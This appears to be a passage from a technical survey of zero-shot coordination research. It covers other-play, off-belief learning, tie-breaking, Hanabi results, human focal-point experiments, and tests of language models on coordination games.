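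Hu and colleagues trained five agents per method on two-player Hanabi. They also paired these agents with Rank Bot, one of the rank-hinting other-play agents described earlier, and with Color Bot, the agent they had trained to signal plays with colour hints. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" to get the partner to play it, while Color Bot hints "red". The table gives average scores under strict scoring.

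| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Level-1 agents scored almost 21 of 25 points with essentially no conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. For about another 28% they knew only the rank, which was often enough, since any 1 is playable early in the game. They gave so many hints that they often ran short of tokens, and late in the game they sometimes risked playing an unknown card if they had lives to spare.

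Level 1 of off-belief learning still scored about a point less in cross-play than other-play. Between agents trained with the same method, the conventions that other-play left in place gained more points than they lost through misunderstandings. Off-belief learning did not overtake other-play until level 2, when it had some conventions too. In three-player games with each agent from a different run, even level 1 outscored other-play, by 20.41 points to 17.36, and level 4 scored 23.02.

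Other-play agents did well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is itself an other-play agent, but their rank convention failed with Color Bot. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 21.78 with Color Bot and 14.46 with Rank Bot. They also did better than other-play agents when paired with a network trained to imitate human players.

The conventions that return at higher levels work better with some partners than others. Scores with Color Bot rose at every level, while scores with Rank Bot peaked at level 2 and then fell by about 1.5 points. The gap between self-play and cross-play widened steadily, from 0.07 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, but remained much smaller than other-play's gap of 2.37. This widening is what one would expect if training errors build up.

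A policy that is unique in theory may still vary between training runs. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied a hierarchy in which each level responds only to the level just below, and noted that the result should also depend only on the base policy. When the levels were trained one after another, level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 partner they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. Training all the levels at the same time raised the score with partners from other runs to 23.16, because each agent had to cope with a partner that kept changing. An extra agent trained to play with every level scored 23.29 in cross-play, 17.62 with Color Bot and 17.01 with Rank Bot. It was weaker than level-4 off-belief agents with Color Bot but stronger with Rank Bot.

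Later implementations of off-belief learning scored higher. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.30 in two-player cross-play at level 6 and 24.47 in three-player cross-play at level 4. However, their simpler method, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied during training, slightly exceeded both scores. This shows that in Hanabi, agents from separate runs can become compatible without reinterpreting past actions. A two-player run of the simpler method took a little over 40 hours, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

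### Simultaneous choices and the order of moves

The uniqueness theorem does not hold when players act at the same time. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers and earn a point for matching. There are no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is identical to self-play, and different runs may settle on different levers.

Hu and colleagues propose turning such a game into one where players take turns but can't see each other's choice until both have moved. The later player assumes the earlier one followed the base policy, while the earlier player expects the later one to follow π₁. The theorem then applies, and each order of moves gives a single policy.

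That policy can score poorly, as in the game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. With a random base policy, the later player thinks the earlier one is equally likely to have pulled any of the ten. Pulling a 1-point lever is then worth 0.1 points on average and pulling the 0.9-point lever 0.09, so at a low temperature the later player picks at random among the nine 1-point levers. The earlier player expects this and does the same. They match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, whereas other-play agents average 0.9. Further levels don't help, because each one assumes a partner who already avoids the 0.9-point lever.

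Off-belief learning puts simultaneous moves in an artificial order, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of order can change the policy. Suppose that cars A and B meet at a one-lane bridge and must decide at the same moment whether to go or wait. They earn 1 point if exactly one goes, lose 1 if both go, and get 0 if both wait. If A moves first in the artificial order, B assumes that A chose at random. Going is then worth 0 points to B on average and waiting is worth 0.5, so B waits and A goes. If B moves first, B goes and A waits.

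Either order earns the full point if both designers use it, and nothing in the task favours one over the other. The order changes neither the payoffs nor what the cars observe, so it works as an arbitrary label, though it marks a player instead of an option. Treutlein and colleagues count a swap of interchangeable players as a symmetry, so putting A first breaks a symmetry under their definition.

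Like other labels, the order helps only if both designers share it. If each designer picks an order at random, the cars earn 1 point half the time, both go a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time, so they average 0.25 points. They would do better to ignore the order and each go with probability 1/3, which earns an average of 0.33.

The problem doesn't arise in Hanabi, where the rules set the turn order. In a simultaneous task whose players differ in some way that matters, designers could base the order on that difference. For example, the car with more to lose from a crash might always move second. The designers would still have to agree on which difference to use and which player it puts first.

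## Is the best label-free method free of arbitrary choices?

When players move at the same time, off-belief learning works only if the designers agree on an artificial order of moves. Other-play can also require an agreement between designers. Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that it is the best learning rule for designers who share no labels, but Treutlein and colleagues formalized that argument in 2021 and found a gap in it. In some tasks, several policies are equally good under other-play but don't work together, so the designers must also agree on how to choose between them.

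### Giving each designer a separate copy of the task

Two tasks are isomorphic if they differ only in their labels. More exactly, an isomorphism from task D to task E is a one-to-one renaming of the players, the states, and each player's actions and observations. The renaming must preserve rewards and all probabilities, including those of the starting states. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a task to itself.

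An isomorphism also maps policies from one task to the other, just as a symmetry relabels a policy within one task. The resulting policy has the same expected score in E as the original has in D.

Treutlein and colleagues used these definitions to build the label-free coordination game. Its players are the designers, and each chooses a learning algorithm, meaning a rule that turns any task into a joint policy, possibly at random. For a given task D, the game runs as follows:

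1. Each designer receives a random copy of D, with new numbers for its players, states, actions and observations.
2. Each designer's algorithm trains a whole team on that copy.
3. A random isomorphism carries each team's policy back to D.
4. Designer 1's team supplies the first player, designer 2's team the second, and so on. All the designers receive the score of this mixed team.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that scores highest when every designer uses it.

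The same paper extended other-play to symmetries that swap players, which changes how designers can train agents. Suppose two interchangeable players each choose A or B. They gain 1 point if their choices differ, lose ½ if both choose A, and lose 1 if both choose B. If one player always picks A and the other always picks B, they score 1 in self-play but only 1/8 under the extended objective, because a player may be paired with a copy of itself. If both players instead pick A with probability 4/7, they average 1/7, which no policy without random choices can equal. Self-play always has a best policy without random choices, so designers can no longer just relabel what the players see and run any self-play algorithm. Treutlein and colleagues instead trained their agents directly on the other-play objective.

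### Two equally good policies that don't work together

The two-stage lever game has two players, two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each player sees which lever the other pulled. The game has four symmetries, since one can swap the levers or not and swap the players or not. Swapping the levers swaps them for both players in both rounds.

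Treutlein and colleagues proved that every policy has a symmetry-equivariant counterpart with the same other-play score, so it is enough to compare policies of that kind:

1. **First round.** Because the levers are interchangeable, each player must pull each lever with probability ½. The players match half the time, for an average of 0 points.
2. **Second round after a match.** Both players can repeat their lever, or both can switch to the other one. Either policy earns 1 point for certain. No symmetry turns one policy into the other, because swapping the levers changes "1, then 1" into "2, then 2" and never into "1, then 2".
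3. **Second round after a mismatch.** Each player repeats its own lever with some probability p, which must be the same for both players and both levers. They match if exactly one of them repeats, so they average 2p(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²] = −(2p − 1)² points. The highest possible value is 0, at p = ½. (The published proof gives 0 for every p, which is a slip in the algebra, but the maximum is 0 either way.)
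4. **Total.** The best expected score is ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½.

"Repeat" and "switch" are therefore both optimal under other-play. But when a repeater plays with a switcher, they always mismatch in the second round if they matched in the first. Their expected score is ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −½.

Suppose a training run produces a repeater with probability q and a switcher otherwise. Agents from two runs have different policies with probability 2q(1 − q), and they average ½ − 2q(1 − q) points. If q is ½, they average 0, which they could also get by pulling levers at random in both rounds. Other-play does not favor either policy, since each scores ½ with copies of itself. This example disproves the claim that other-play is always the best rule for designers without shared labels.

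Ties may also explain some of other-play's failures in Hanabi. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in the 2020 experiment may come from the method itself rather than from incomplete training. Incomplete training did contribute, but removing the agents' leftover colour preferences later closed only about 1 point of the gap.

Small details of a task can affect whether a tie arises. In a version of the lever game with ten levers, players who have matched can't reliably switch together because there are nine other levers to choose from, so repeating is their only optimal choice.

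Counting more relabelings as symmetries might remove ties, but it can also rule out useful strategies. Treutlein and colleagues show this by translating the ten-lever game into the format of a 1988 theory by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. That format allows relabeling the levers in the second round without relabeling them in the first, so the players can't use "the same lever as before" and must choose at random in both rounds. They average −1.6 points, compared with −0.7 under other-play.

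A better notion of symmetry would remove ties without removing useful ways to coordinate. In 2025, Muglich and colleagues tried relabelings that preserve the expected scores of optimal policies, even if they don't preserve the task's dynamics. Training with these relabelings improved coordination between separately trained agents more than training with the task's own symmetries.

### Breaking ties with a shared random network

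Treutlein and colleagues took another approach, which they call other-play with tie-breaking. Each designer trains several teams with other-play, gives each team a score that doesn't depend on labels, and keeps the team with the highest score. The program computes this score in four steps:

1. It runs 2,048 episodes in which the players use randomly relabeled versions of the team's policy.
2. It renumbers the labels in the record of each episode by order of appearance. A player's first lever becomes 0, and if the player later pulls a different lever, that one becomes 1.
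3. It feeds each record to a neural network with random weights, which turns the record into a number. It does this for every order in which the players could be listed and takes the average.
4. It averages these numbers over all the episodes.

The network is never trained. The designers share the random seed that sets its weights, so they all have the same network. After a first-round match, repeating the lever gives the sequence "0, 0" in every copy of the task, and switching gives "0, 1". The network will almost certainly score the two policies differently, and the seed determines which one scores higher.

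Sharing a seed for the training itself would not be enough. Two designers who use different labels would train on different data, which probably has the same effect as using different seeds, so they could still end up with incompatible policies.

The paper's main theorem is that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free coordination problem for every task. It earns the highest possible other-play score, which is ½ in the two-stage lever game. If all the designers use it, none can gain by switching algorithms.

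The proof first shows that the tie-breaker leads all designers to equivalent policies, so their mixed team does as well as a single optimal team. It then shows that no other shared algorithm can do better, because random labels make its agents behave like a symmetry-equivariant policy. Finally, it shows that no designer can gain by changing algorithms alone. If one could, all the designers in interchangeable positions could make the same change with a small probability p. The chance that exactly one of them changes is roughly proportional to p, and the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to p². For a small enough p, the designers would therefore gain on average, which contradicts the second result.

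The theorem requires a tie-breaker that gives different scores to any two policies that differ in a way that matters. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a random tie-breaker does this with probability 1 if its numbers depend on both the task and the record of play. They used a simpler version in their experiments and did not prove that it has this property.

### The experiments

Treutlein and colleagues tested the method on the two-stage lever game and on an asymmetric lever game, which has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the players gain 1 point if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and otherwise lose 1. In the third round, only the first player's choice matters, and the team gains 1 point if that player pulls lever 3.

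This extra task makes the players different, so a policy can give them different roles. If they mismatch in the first round, one can stay with its lever while the other moves to it, which guarantees a match in the second. Either player could be the one to move. After a first-round match, they can again repeat or switch. These two choices give four incompatible optimal policies, each with an expected score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

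For each game, the researchers trained 320 teams with other-play and divided them into ten groups of 32 to represent ten designers. The tie-breaker picked one team from up to 32 candidates in each group. The table shows the scores of agents from different groups playing together, averaged over 20 random networks.

| Candidates per designer | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
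| 1 (other-play alone) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Theoretical maximum | 0.50 | 2.00 |

More candidates help because a designer can pick the favoured policy only if one of the training runs has found it. In the two-stage game, the teams split 51% to 49% between the two optimal policies, so a designer with two candidates lacks the favoured policy about one time in four, and a designer with eight about one time in 250. In the asymmetric game, the rarest of the four policies made up 16% of the teams, so designers need more candidates to find it reliably.

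One of these games has only two kinds of optimal policy, and the other has four. A large game such as Hanabi may have so many conventions of nearly equal value that two designers rarely train the same one. A tie-breaker would then have no common policy to select.

### Why the formal problem misses its aim

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the label-free coordination problem is the wrong formal target, and they did not present their optimal method as a solution to zero-shot coordination. The original aim was to find agents that can cooperate without an arbitrary prior agreement. The formal problem rules out agreements about labels but lets designers share any amount of code, including a random network whose only purpose is to make them choose alike. The network's shared seed coordinates their choices just as the instruction "pull lever 3" would if their levers had the same numbers.

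The experiments show how arbitrary the result can be. Treutlein and colleagues consider it reasonable to repeat a lever that has just worked, but only 4 of their 20 random networks led to that policy. Designers who shared one of the other 16 would build agents that both abandon a matching lever after finding it. Such agents earn ½ with each other but −½ with a partner who repeats the lever.

A shared seed could still be useful in practice. A standards body could publish one for a whole industry, and it would settle ties even in tasks nobody had foreseen. It would not help with partners who hadn't adopted the standard.

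Designers might instead choose the same natural tie-breaker without having to agree on it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest a preference for simple policies, which could favour repeating over switching. This preference may already affect training, which could help explain why the simplest networks coordinated best in the 2020 Hanabi experiment. But "simple" has no single meaning. For example, two designers who measure simplicity by program length may rank the same policies differently if they use different programming languages.

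Another option is to choose the policy that training produces most often. In the asymmetric game, 44% of the teams learned the same policy, more than twice the share of any other. In that policy, the players repeat after a match, and the second player moves after a mismatch. Choosing the most common policy would be useless in the two-stage game, where 163 teams learned one policy and 157 the other, a difference that chance easily explains. How often each policy appears may also depend on the network and the training algorithm, so designers with different software could choose different policies.

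In the asymmetric game, even a good tie-breaker can't select a sensible optimal policy, because every optimal policy requires one particular player to switch levers after a mismatch, and Treutlein and colleagues consider the choice of player arbitrary. They would prefer both players to choose at random between the first two levers after a mismatch. If such players repeat their choices after a match, they average 0 points in the first round, ½ in the second and 1 in the third, for a total of 1.5. Optimal policies score 2, so this policy can't be part of any optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem. Yet it would do much better than other-play without a tie-breaker, which averaged 0.90 when players from different designers were paired.

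The choice of which player moves is arbitrary, even though both designers can see in the rules that only the first player has an extra task. One designer could reason that the player with more to do should stay put, but another could just as well give the extra work of moving to the player who already has a special role.

### Sharing ideas but not implementation details

Treutlein and colleagues restated the problem of zero-shot coordination. In their version, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, such as "prefer to repeat what worked", but not on labels, random seeds, parameters or code, so they can't agree to share a random network. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen task.

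This version fits the original aim better, but the paper acknowledges that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. The label-free coordination game can't distinguish the two, because it treats an algorithm only as a rule that turns tasks into policies. A rule based on a sensible principle and one based on a random network are the same kind of mathematical object. Allowing only short instructions in plain language would not help, since "after a match, switch levers" is as short and plain as "after a match, repeat".

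One could represent an idea by P, the probability distribution of the programs that competent designers would write from it. The goal would be to find the idea with the highest average score when each designer's program is drawn independently from P. But somebody would have to specify P, which depends on the designers' education, tools and habits. If they all learned from the same textbook, P would include the textbook's arbitrary choices.

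Later researchers have tested parts of the revised statement but haven't settled where the line falls. Wolski and colleagues in effect sampled from P when they varied the code for other-play on the Yokai benchmark. Changing details such as the network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule made little difference to cross-play. But all the variants came from one team's understanding of the method, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when designers interpret an idea differently.

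Hayler and colleagues came closer to sharing only ideas by giving language models a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text of general principles that independent developers could all adopt. Under their handwritten version, a model should avoid signals that an equivalent convention could replace and avoid assigning roles that symmetric players could swap. With this text, when the models chose their moves directly, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of nine small games and GPT-5.2 in five. When the models wrote whole policies as code, the text narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games.

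The text also made agents too cautious. In games where partners could have formed a convention during play, the agents kept choosing the safe option. The lever games suggest why such principles are hard to write. A strict ban on replaceable conventions would rule out repeating as well as switching, and the players would score 0 instead of ½. The test for roles applies only to symmetric players, so it would allow the arbitrary choice of who moves in the asymmetric game.

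Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better text by trial and error on two of the games. It found a shorter one that recommends actions that remain "reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". This text outperformed the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains when different models were paired, but other models gained nothing when paired with separate runs of themselves. Such a search selects whatever wording raises the score, so it could in principle find a text that works because of quirks the models share, not because of the idea it expresses.

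Newer models may need even less guidance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and the goal of cooperating with independently produced partners. Each model wrote a policy as code and improved it by testing it in self-play, without access to other runs. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, policies from GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 with policies from other runs, compared with 6.6 and 4.8 for other-play agents.

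Two runs of the same model share its weights and software, which are implementation details on any reading of the revised statement. Chirra and colleagues also found that policies from different companies' models worked well together, so shared weights and software are a less likely explanation for the agreement. But all the models received the same description, with the same names for everything, and they may have learned similar habits from similar text. The experiment therefore can't show how much of their agreement came from reasoning about the task and how much from shared labels and habits.

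## What is lost when agents ignore labels that others would use?

Other-play and off-belief learning protect agents from labels that their partners read differently. But when partners would read a label the same way, agents that ignore it lose a chance to coordinate. The size of this loss depends on how often the label would have led both partners to the same option. Economists have measured this in people since the 1990s, and researchers have recently asked language models the same questions.

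### How often people match

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) turned Schelling's informal questions into a controlled experiment. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes the method. Participants first pick any option they like, with no reason to coordinate. They then earn money for guessing what somebody else picked. In a third task, two players earn money only if they choose the same option. Comparing the three tasks shows whether people who want to coordinate do more than guess each other's favourites.

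The usual measure is the probability that two participants drawn at random gave the same answer. If n people answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, this probability is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Dividing it by the rate for random choice gives an index that is about 1 when people match no more often than chance.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden returned to these tasks with Nicholas Bardsley in 2010, running experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for some of the questions. One question in Nottingham offered five options: win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win a trophy or win nothing. Pairs who were just picking matched 29% of the time, against 20% for random choice, while pairs trying to coordinate matched 87% of the time, mostly on money. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana,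 Nevada and Ontario, trying to coordinate raised the match rate from 24% to 58%, with Florida the clear favourite. Across all 14 questions in each city, people who tried to coordinate matched 2.18 times as often as chance in Nottingham and 1.85 times as often in Amsterdam.

Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) ran the experiment closest to the lever game, reported in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*. They showed 210 students a pie with one red slice and up to ten white ones. In the simplest version, two players earned the same amount if they chose the same slice, whichever it was, and nothing otherwise. The program rotated each player's pie at random, so players couldn't use position to coordinate. The number of slices stayed the same for each student.

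| Slices | Share choosing red | Match rate | Match rate for random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 71% | 33% |
| 7 | 92% | 84% | 14% |
| 11 | 92% | 85% | 9% |

Players who ignored colour would lose 8 percentage points in their chance of coordinating with two slices and 76 with eleven. The loss grows because random choices match less often as options are added, and because a single red slice stands out more among ten white ones than beside one.

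Another 98 students saw pies of all four sizes, and between 93% and 96% of them chose red at each size, even with two slices. They saw no results until the end, so they can't have learned from success. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that students noticed that the odd colour was useful in the large pies and applied the idea to the small ones.

### When people fail to use a label

Some labels that look useful don't help people coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave students in San Diego three cards and paid them $5 if they chose the same card as a partner. When the cards were labeled James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin, the only city. When they were labeled Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose the city, and the players matched about a third of the time, no better than chance.

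The students could see which card was different, since 92% of others chose Shanghai when Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid them to find the odd one out. But when the names were famous, players trying to coordinate seem to have thought about which one others would favour, and three were good candidates. Replacing Shanghai with the less famous Tianjin didn't help, as only 22% then chose the city. An agent that ignored the names and chose at random would have lost nothing in either game with famous presidents.

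Labels are also less effective when the players want different outcomes. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that salient labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal, but that even minute differences between the players' payoffs caused many failures. In one game, University of Chicago students chose between the Sears Tower, a famous local landmark, and the AT&T Building, though they only imagined playing with another student (web appendix). Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) report in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that in Crawford and colleagues' two-option games, a payoff difference of as little as 2% could push coordination below the rate for random choice.

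Crawford and colleagues explain this with level-k theory, in which each player responds to a partner who reasons one step less. Suppose that player 1 earns slightly more if they meet at the tower and player 2 slightly more if they meet at the other building:

1. A player at the lowest level leans towards the place that pays them more and uses labels only to break ties. Player 1 therefore tends to choose the tower, and player 2 the other building.
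2. A player at the next level expects this and goes where the partner is likely to be. Player 1 now chooses the other building, and player 2 the tower.
3. One level higher, both switch back.

Two players at the same level tend to choose different options, so they can do worse than if they chose at random. When payoffs are equal, players at every level choose the tower.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Rojo Arjona and colleagues changed their game so that the red slice paid 10.1 to one player and 10 to the other, while one of the white slices paid them 10 and 10.1. Any remaining white slices paid the same as red. With two slices, the match rate fell from 58% to 50%, the rate expected by chance. With eleven, where the red slice was more conspicuous, it fell from 85% to 61%. Even when the payoffs were 15 and 6, players with eleven slices still matched 57% of the time.

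Isoni and colleagues tested whether conflict harms coordination less when people know less about it. Two players each had a base on a grid and claimed discs worth £10 or £11, earning nothing if both claimed the same disc. A disc could lie nearer to one base, and this nearness acted as a label because it didn't affect the disc's value. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who could see the whole conflict. Hiding the exact payoffs from both players made nearness more useful, but these pairs still coordinated less well than pairs with no conflict.

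The same paper describes earlier experiments in which labels on players helped even though the players' interests conflicted. People coordinated according to which player the instructions described as moving first, even though the game was equivalent to one with simultaneous moves. Off-belief learning needs this kind of artificial order for such games, and people apparently adopted it without agreeing to it beforehand.

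All the agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so this kind of conflict can't arise there. It can arise between agents that act for different owners, such as two cars that each want to cross a bridge first.

### How much agreement makes a label worth using

Suppose that ten levers pay the same and one is red. If a share q of people choose red and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, two people match with probability

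q² + (1 − q)²/9.

If half choose red, the chance that two partners match is 0.25 + 0.028, or about 28%, compared with 10% if nobody can use the colour. At the 92% rate that Rojo Arjona and colleagues observed with eleven slices, the chance would be about 85%.

An agent that knows people often choose red can match a person more often than two people match each other. If half of people choose red, an agent that always chooses red matches a person half the time, while an agent that chooses at random matches one time in ten, whatever people do. If q is the share of people who choose red, ignoring the label therefore lowers the agent's match rate by q − 0.1, which is 40 percentage points at q = 0.5 and 82 points at q = 0.92.

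The comparison changes if the structure of the task offers a safe option, like the lever that pays 0.9. Suppose the other nine levers pay 1 and one of them is red. If a share q of a population chooses red and the rest spread over the other eight full-value levers, the population averages q² + (1 − q)²/8 points. This exceeds the 0.9 they would get by all pulling the safe lever only when q is above about 0.95. The threshold is also about 0.95 if everyone who doesn't choose red pulls the 0.9 lever. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, reach the same figure for a game with two options that pay 10 and one that pays 9.

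Very few labels would pass this test. The red slice among eleven would fail at 92%, though it would just pass at the 95% observed among students who had seen several sizes of pie. Designers who can set one rule for all their agents will usually do better with the safe lever than with a label that most people notice.

The threshold is much lower for a single agent that can't change its partner's habits. If the partner pulls the red lever with probability p and the safe 0.9 lever otherwise, pulling red earns p on average and the safe lever earns 0.9(1 − p). Red is better when p exceeds 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. If the partner pulls red 70% of the time, red earns 0.70 and the safe lever 0.27, even though both players would earn 0.9 if they always pulled the safe lever.

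Both thresholds fall as the safe option gets worse:

| Payoff of the safe lever | Share needed for a common habit to beat it | Probability at which red is the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 20% |

The last column assumes that a partner who doesn't pull red always pulls the safe lever, but people often overlook such an option. Faillo and colleagues describe games from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments in which four options paid 10 and one paid 9. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often. One suggested reason is that the Amsterdam participants had also answered questions in which the best answer was the odd one out. If a partner pulls the safe lever only 20% of the time, red is the better choice if the partner pulls red more than 18% of the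 time.

Labels can also draw people away from the option that pays most. In another of Rojo Arjona and colleagues' games, one white slice paid both players 11 and every other slice, including the red one, paid 10. With two slices, 96% chose the better-paid slice and players matched 93% of the time. With eleven slices, 27% chose red instead, and the match rate fell to 59%. If both players had looked only at payoffs, they would have matched every time and earned the most.

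### Do language models share people's labels?

An agent can use people's labels only if it knows which ones they would choose. Language models may get this knowledge from the large collections of text they learn from. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games*, suggest that a label's prominence is correlated with how often it occurs in such collections.

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 language models. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. As in the human experiments, the models had to pick an option, guess a partner's pick, or try to match it. The main results combine the answers of seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, all released in 2024 or 2025.

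When asked simply to pick an option, the models matched one another more often than people did, partly because a model tends to repeat its own choice, whereas people's tastes differ. When asked to coordinate, the pooled models did about as well as people in Amsterdam and clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families. The pooled scores include pairs of answers from the same model, so they probably overstate how well two different models would coordinate.

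| Average index when trying to coordinate (chance = 1) | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' largest failures came on questions where people relied on everyday culture. On the prize question, the models mostly chose chocolate instead of money and matched 54% of the time, compared with 87% for people. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. People who guessed a partner's pick from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

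On the question about Florida and the other places, the models chose whichever option came first almost every time. An option's position is also a label, but it helps partners coordinate only if they receive the list in the same order. Longer reasoning did not prevent this. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway.

Aharon and colleagues then told the models to choose like people from Nottingham with a partner from the same city. The models picked Saturday night almost every time, and their match rate on that question rose to about 95%. Another prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, which led the models to choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. When they guessed one another's picks under that prompt, their match rate on the question rose to 95%, compared with 55% for people. But people had mostly chosen Florida,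 so the prompt helped the models match one another and not people.

Aharon and colleagues also drew answers from a mixed pool of people and GPT-oss-120B and compared the index with that of people alone. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed pool's index was 0.87 lower in Nottingham, at about 1.31 compared with 2.18, and 0.54 lower in Amsterdam, also at about 1.31.

Pairs of one person and the model did worse than these averages. If half the answers come from people and half from the model, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two model answers, and half are mixed. Suppose two model answers match only as often as chance, for an index of 1. The index for mixed pairs is then 2 × 1.31 − ½ × 2.18 − ½ × 1 = 1.03 in Nottingham and about 1.2 in Amsterdam. If the model's answers match each other more often than chance, both figures are lower. A person and the model therefore matched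 little more often than chance, and perhaps less often.

The standard prompt put the model at a disadvantage in this comparison by saying that its partner was another language model. When the prompt described the partner as a person from the same city, the index fell by only 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam. Part of the original failure therefore came from wrong information about the partner, which a designer can correct.

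Models did better with people when the label was spatial. Aharon and colleagues paired models with the recorded choices of students in a bargaining game on a grid, where two players each assigned every disc to themselves or the other player. If they agreed on a disc, the chosen player received its value; otherwise, both lost a fifth of it. Pairs of students averaged 51.5 points in total, while a student and GPT-oss-120B averaged about 60.6. The model played much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. With the smaller GPT-oss-20B, the total dropped to about 47.3, so models don't automatically share this label with people either.

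Some tasks, such as the cat-or-dog game, have no widely known answer comparable to Saturday night. This may be why language models gave the game's light opposite meanings.

### Tasks that lose much and tasks that lose little

The loss is greatest when partners must make a single choice among many interchangeable options and one option has a mark that nearly everyone notices. The eleven-slice pie meets these conditions, and a player that ignores labels loses most of the available reward in it. Choosing a meeting place, naming a shared file or picking one item from a row of identical items may have the same structure. More training can't recover the loss in such tasks, because their structure contains nothing for an agent to learn.

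Agents lose little by ignoring labels when the structure of the task already leads partners to a good joint plan. In two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues' agents came so close to a perfect score with partners from other runs that a shared colour code could add at most 0.55 points. Hanabi players also take many turns and see each other's moves, whereas players in the lever game choose once, without seeing their partner's choice. Benchmarks like Hanabi are therefore a poor measure of how much agents lose by ignoring labels in a single choice.

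Penalties for mismatching make a safe option more attractive relative to following a label. If a mismatch in the lever game with the 0.9 lever loses 1 point instead of earning nothing, about 97% of people must follow the red label for it to beat the safe lever, up from about 95%. If there is no safe option, the same penalty increases the loss from ignoring the label. With ten equal levers, random choice then averages −0.8 points, while a population in which 92% choose red averages about 0.7.

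The benefit of using a label depends on the partner as much as on the task. An agent that recognises the red slice gains a great deal with people who choose it, but an agent that confidently chooses Ontario with people who choose Florida does worse than one that picks at random. Using a label helps only if the agent can guess its partner's choice better than chance, and the results from Nottingham show that a capable language model can fail to do so on ordinary questions.

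## How well do label-ignoring agents play with people?

The Hanabi scores so far came almost entirely from games between programs. People have their own habits, so an agent that avoids arbitrary conventions might suit them better than a self-play agent does, or it might fail to understand them. Researchers have tested other-play and off-belief agents with human players in three trials, and also with networks that imitate human players.

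Hanabi is only a limited test of label use. Its most obvious labels are the colours, but none of the human conventions in these studies gives red a different meaning from blue. An agent that treats all colours alike therefore loses little that people would use. The results mainly show whether people and agents understand each other's conventions.

### The first trial with other-play

In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and knew nothing about how either worked. Some deals are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent.

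People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the agents were equally good, such a lopsided result would occur about four times in a thousand.

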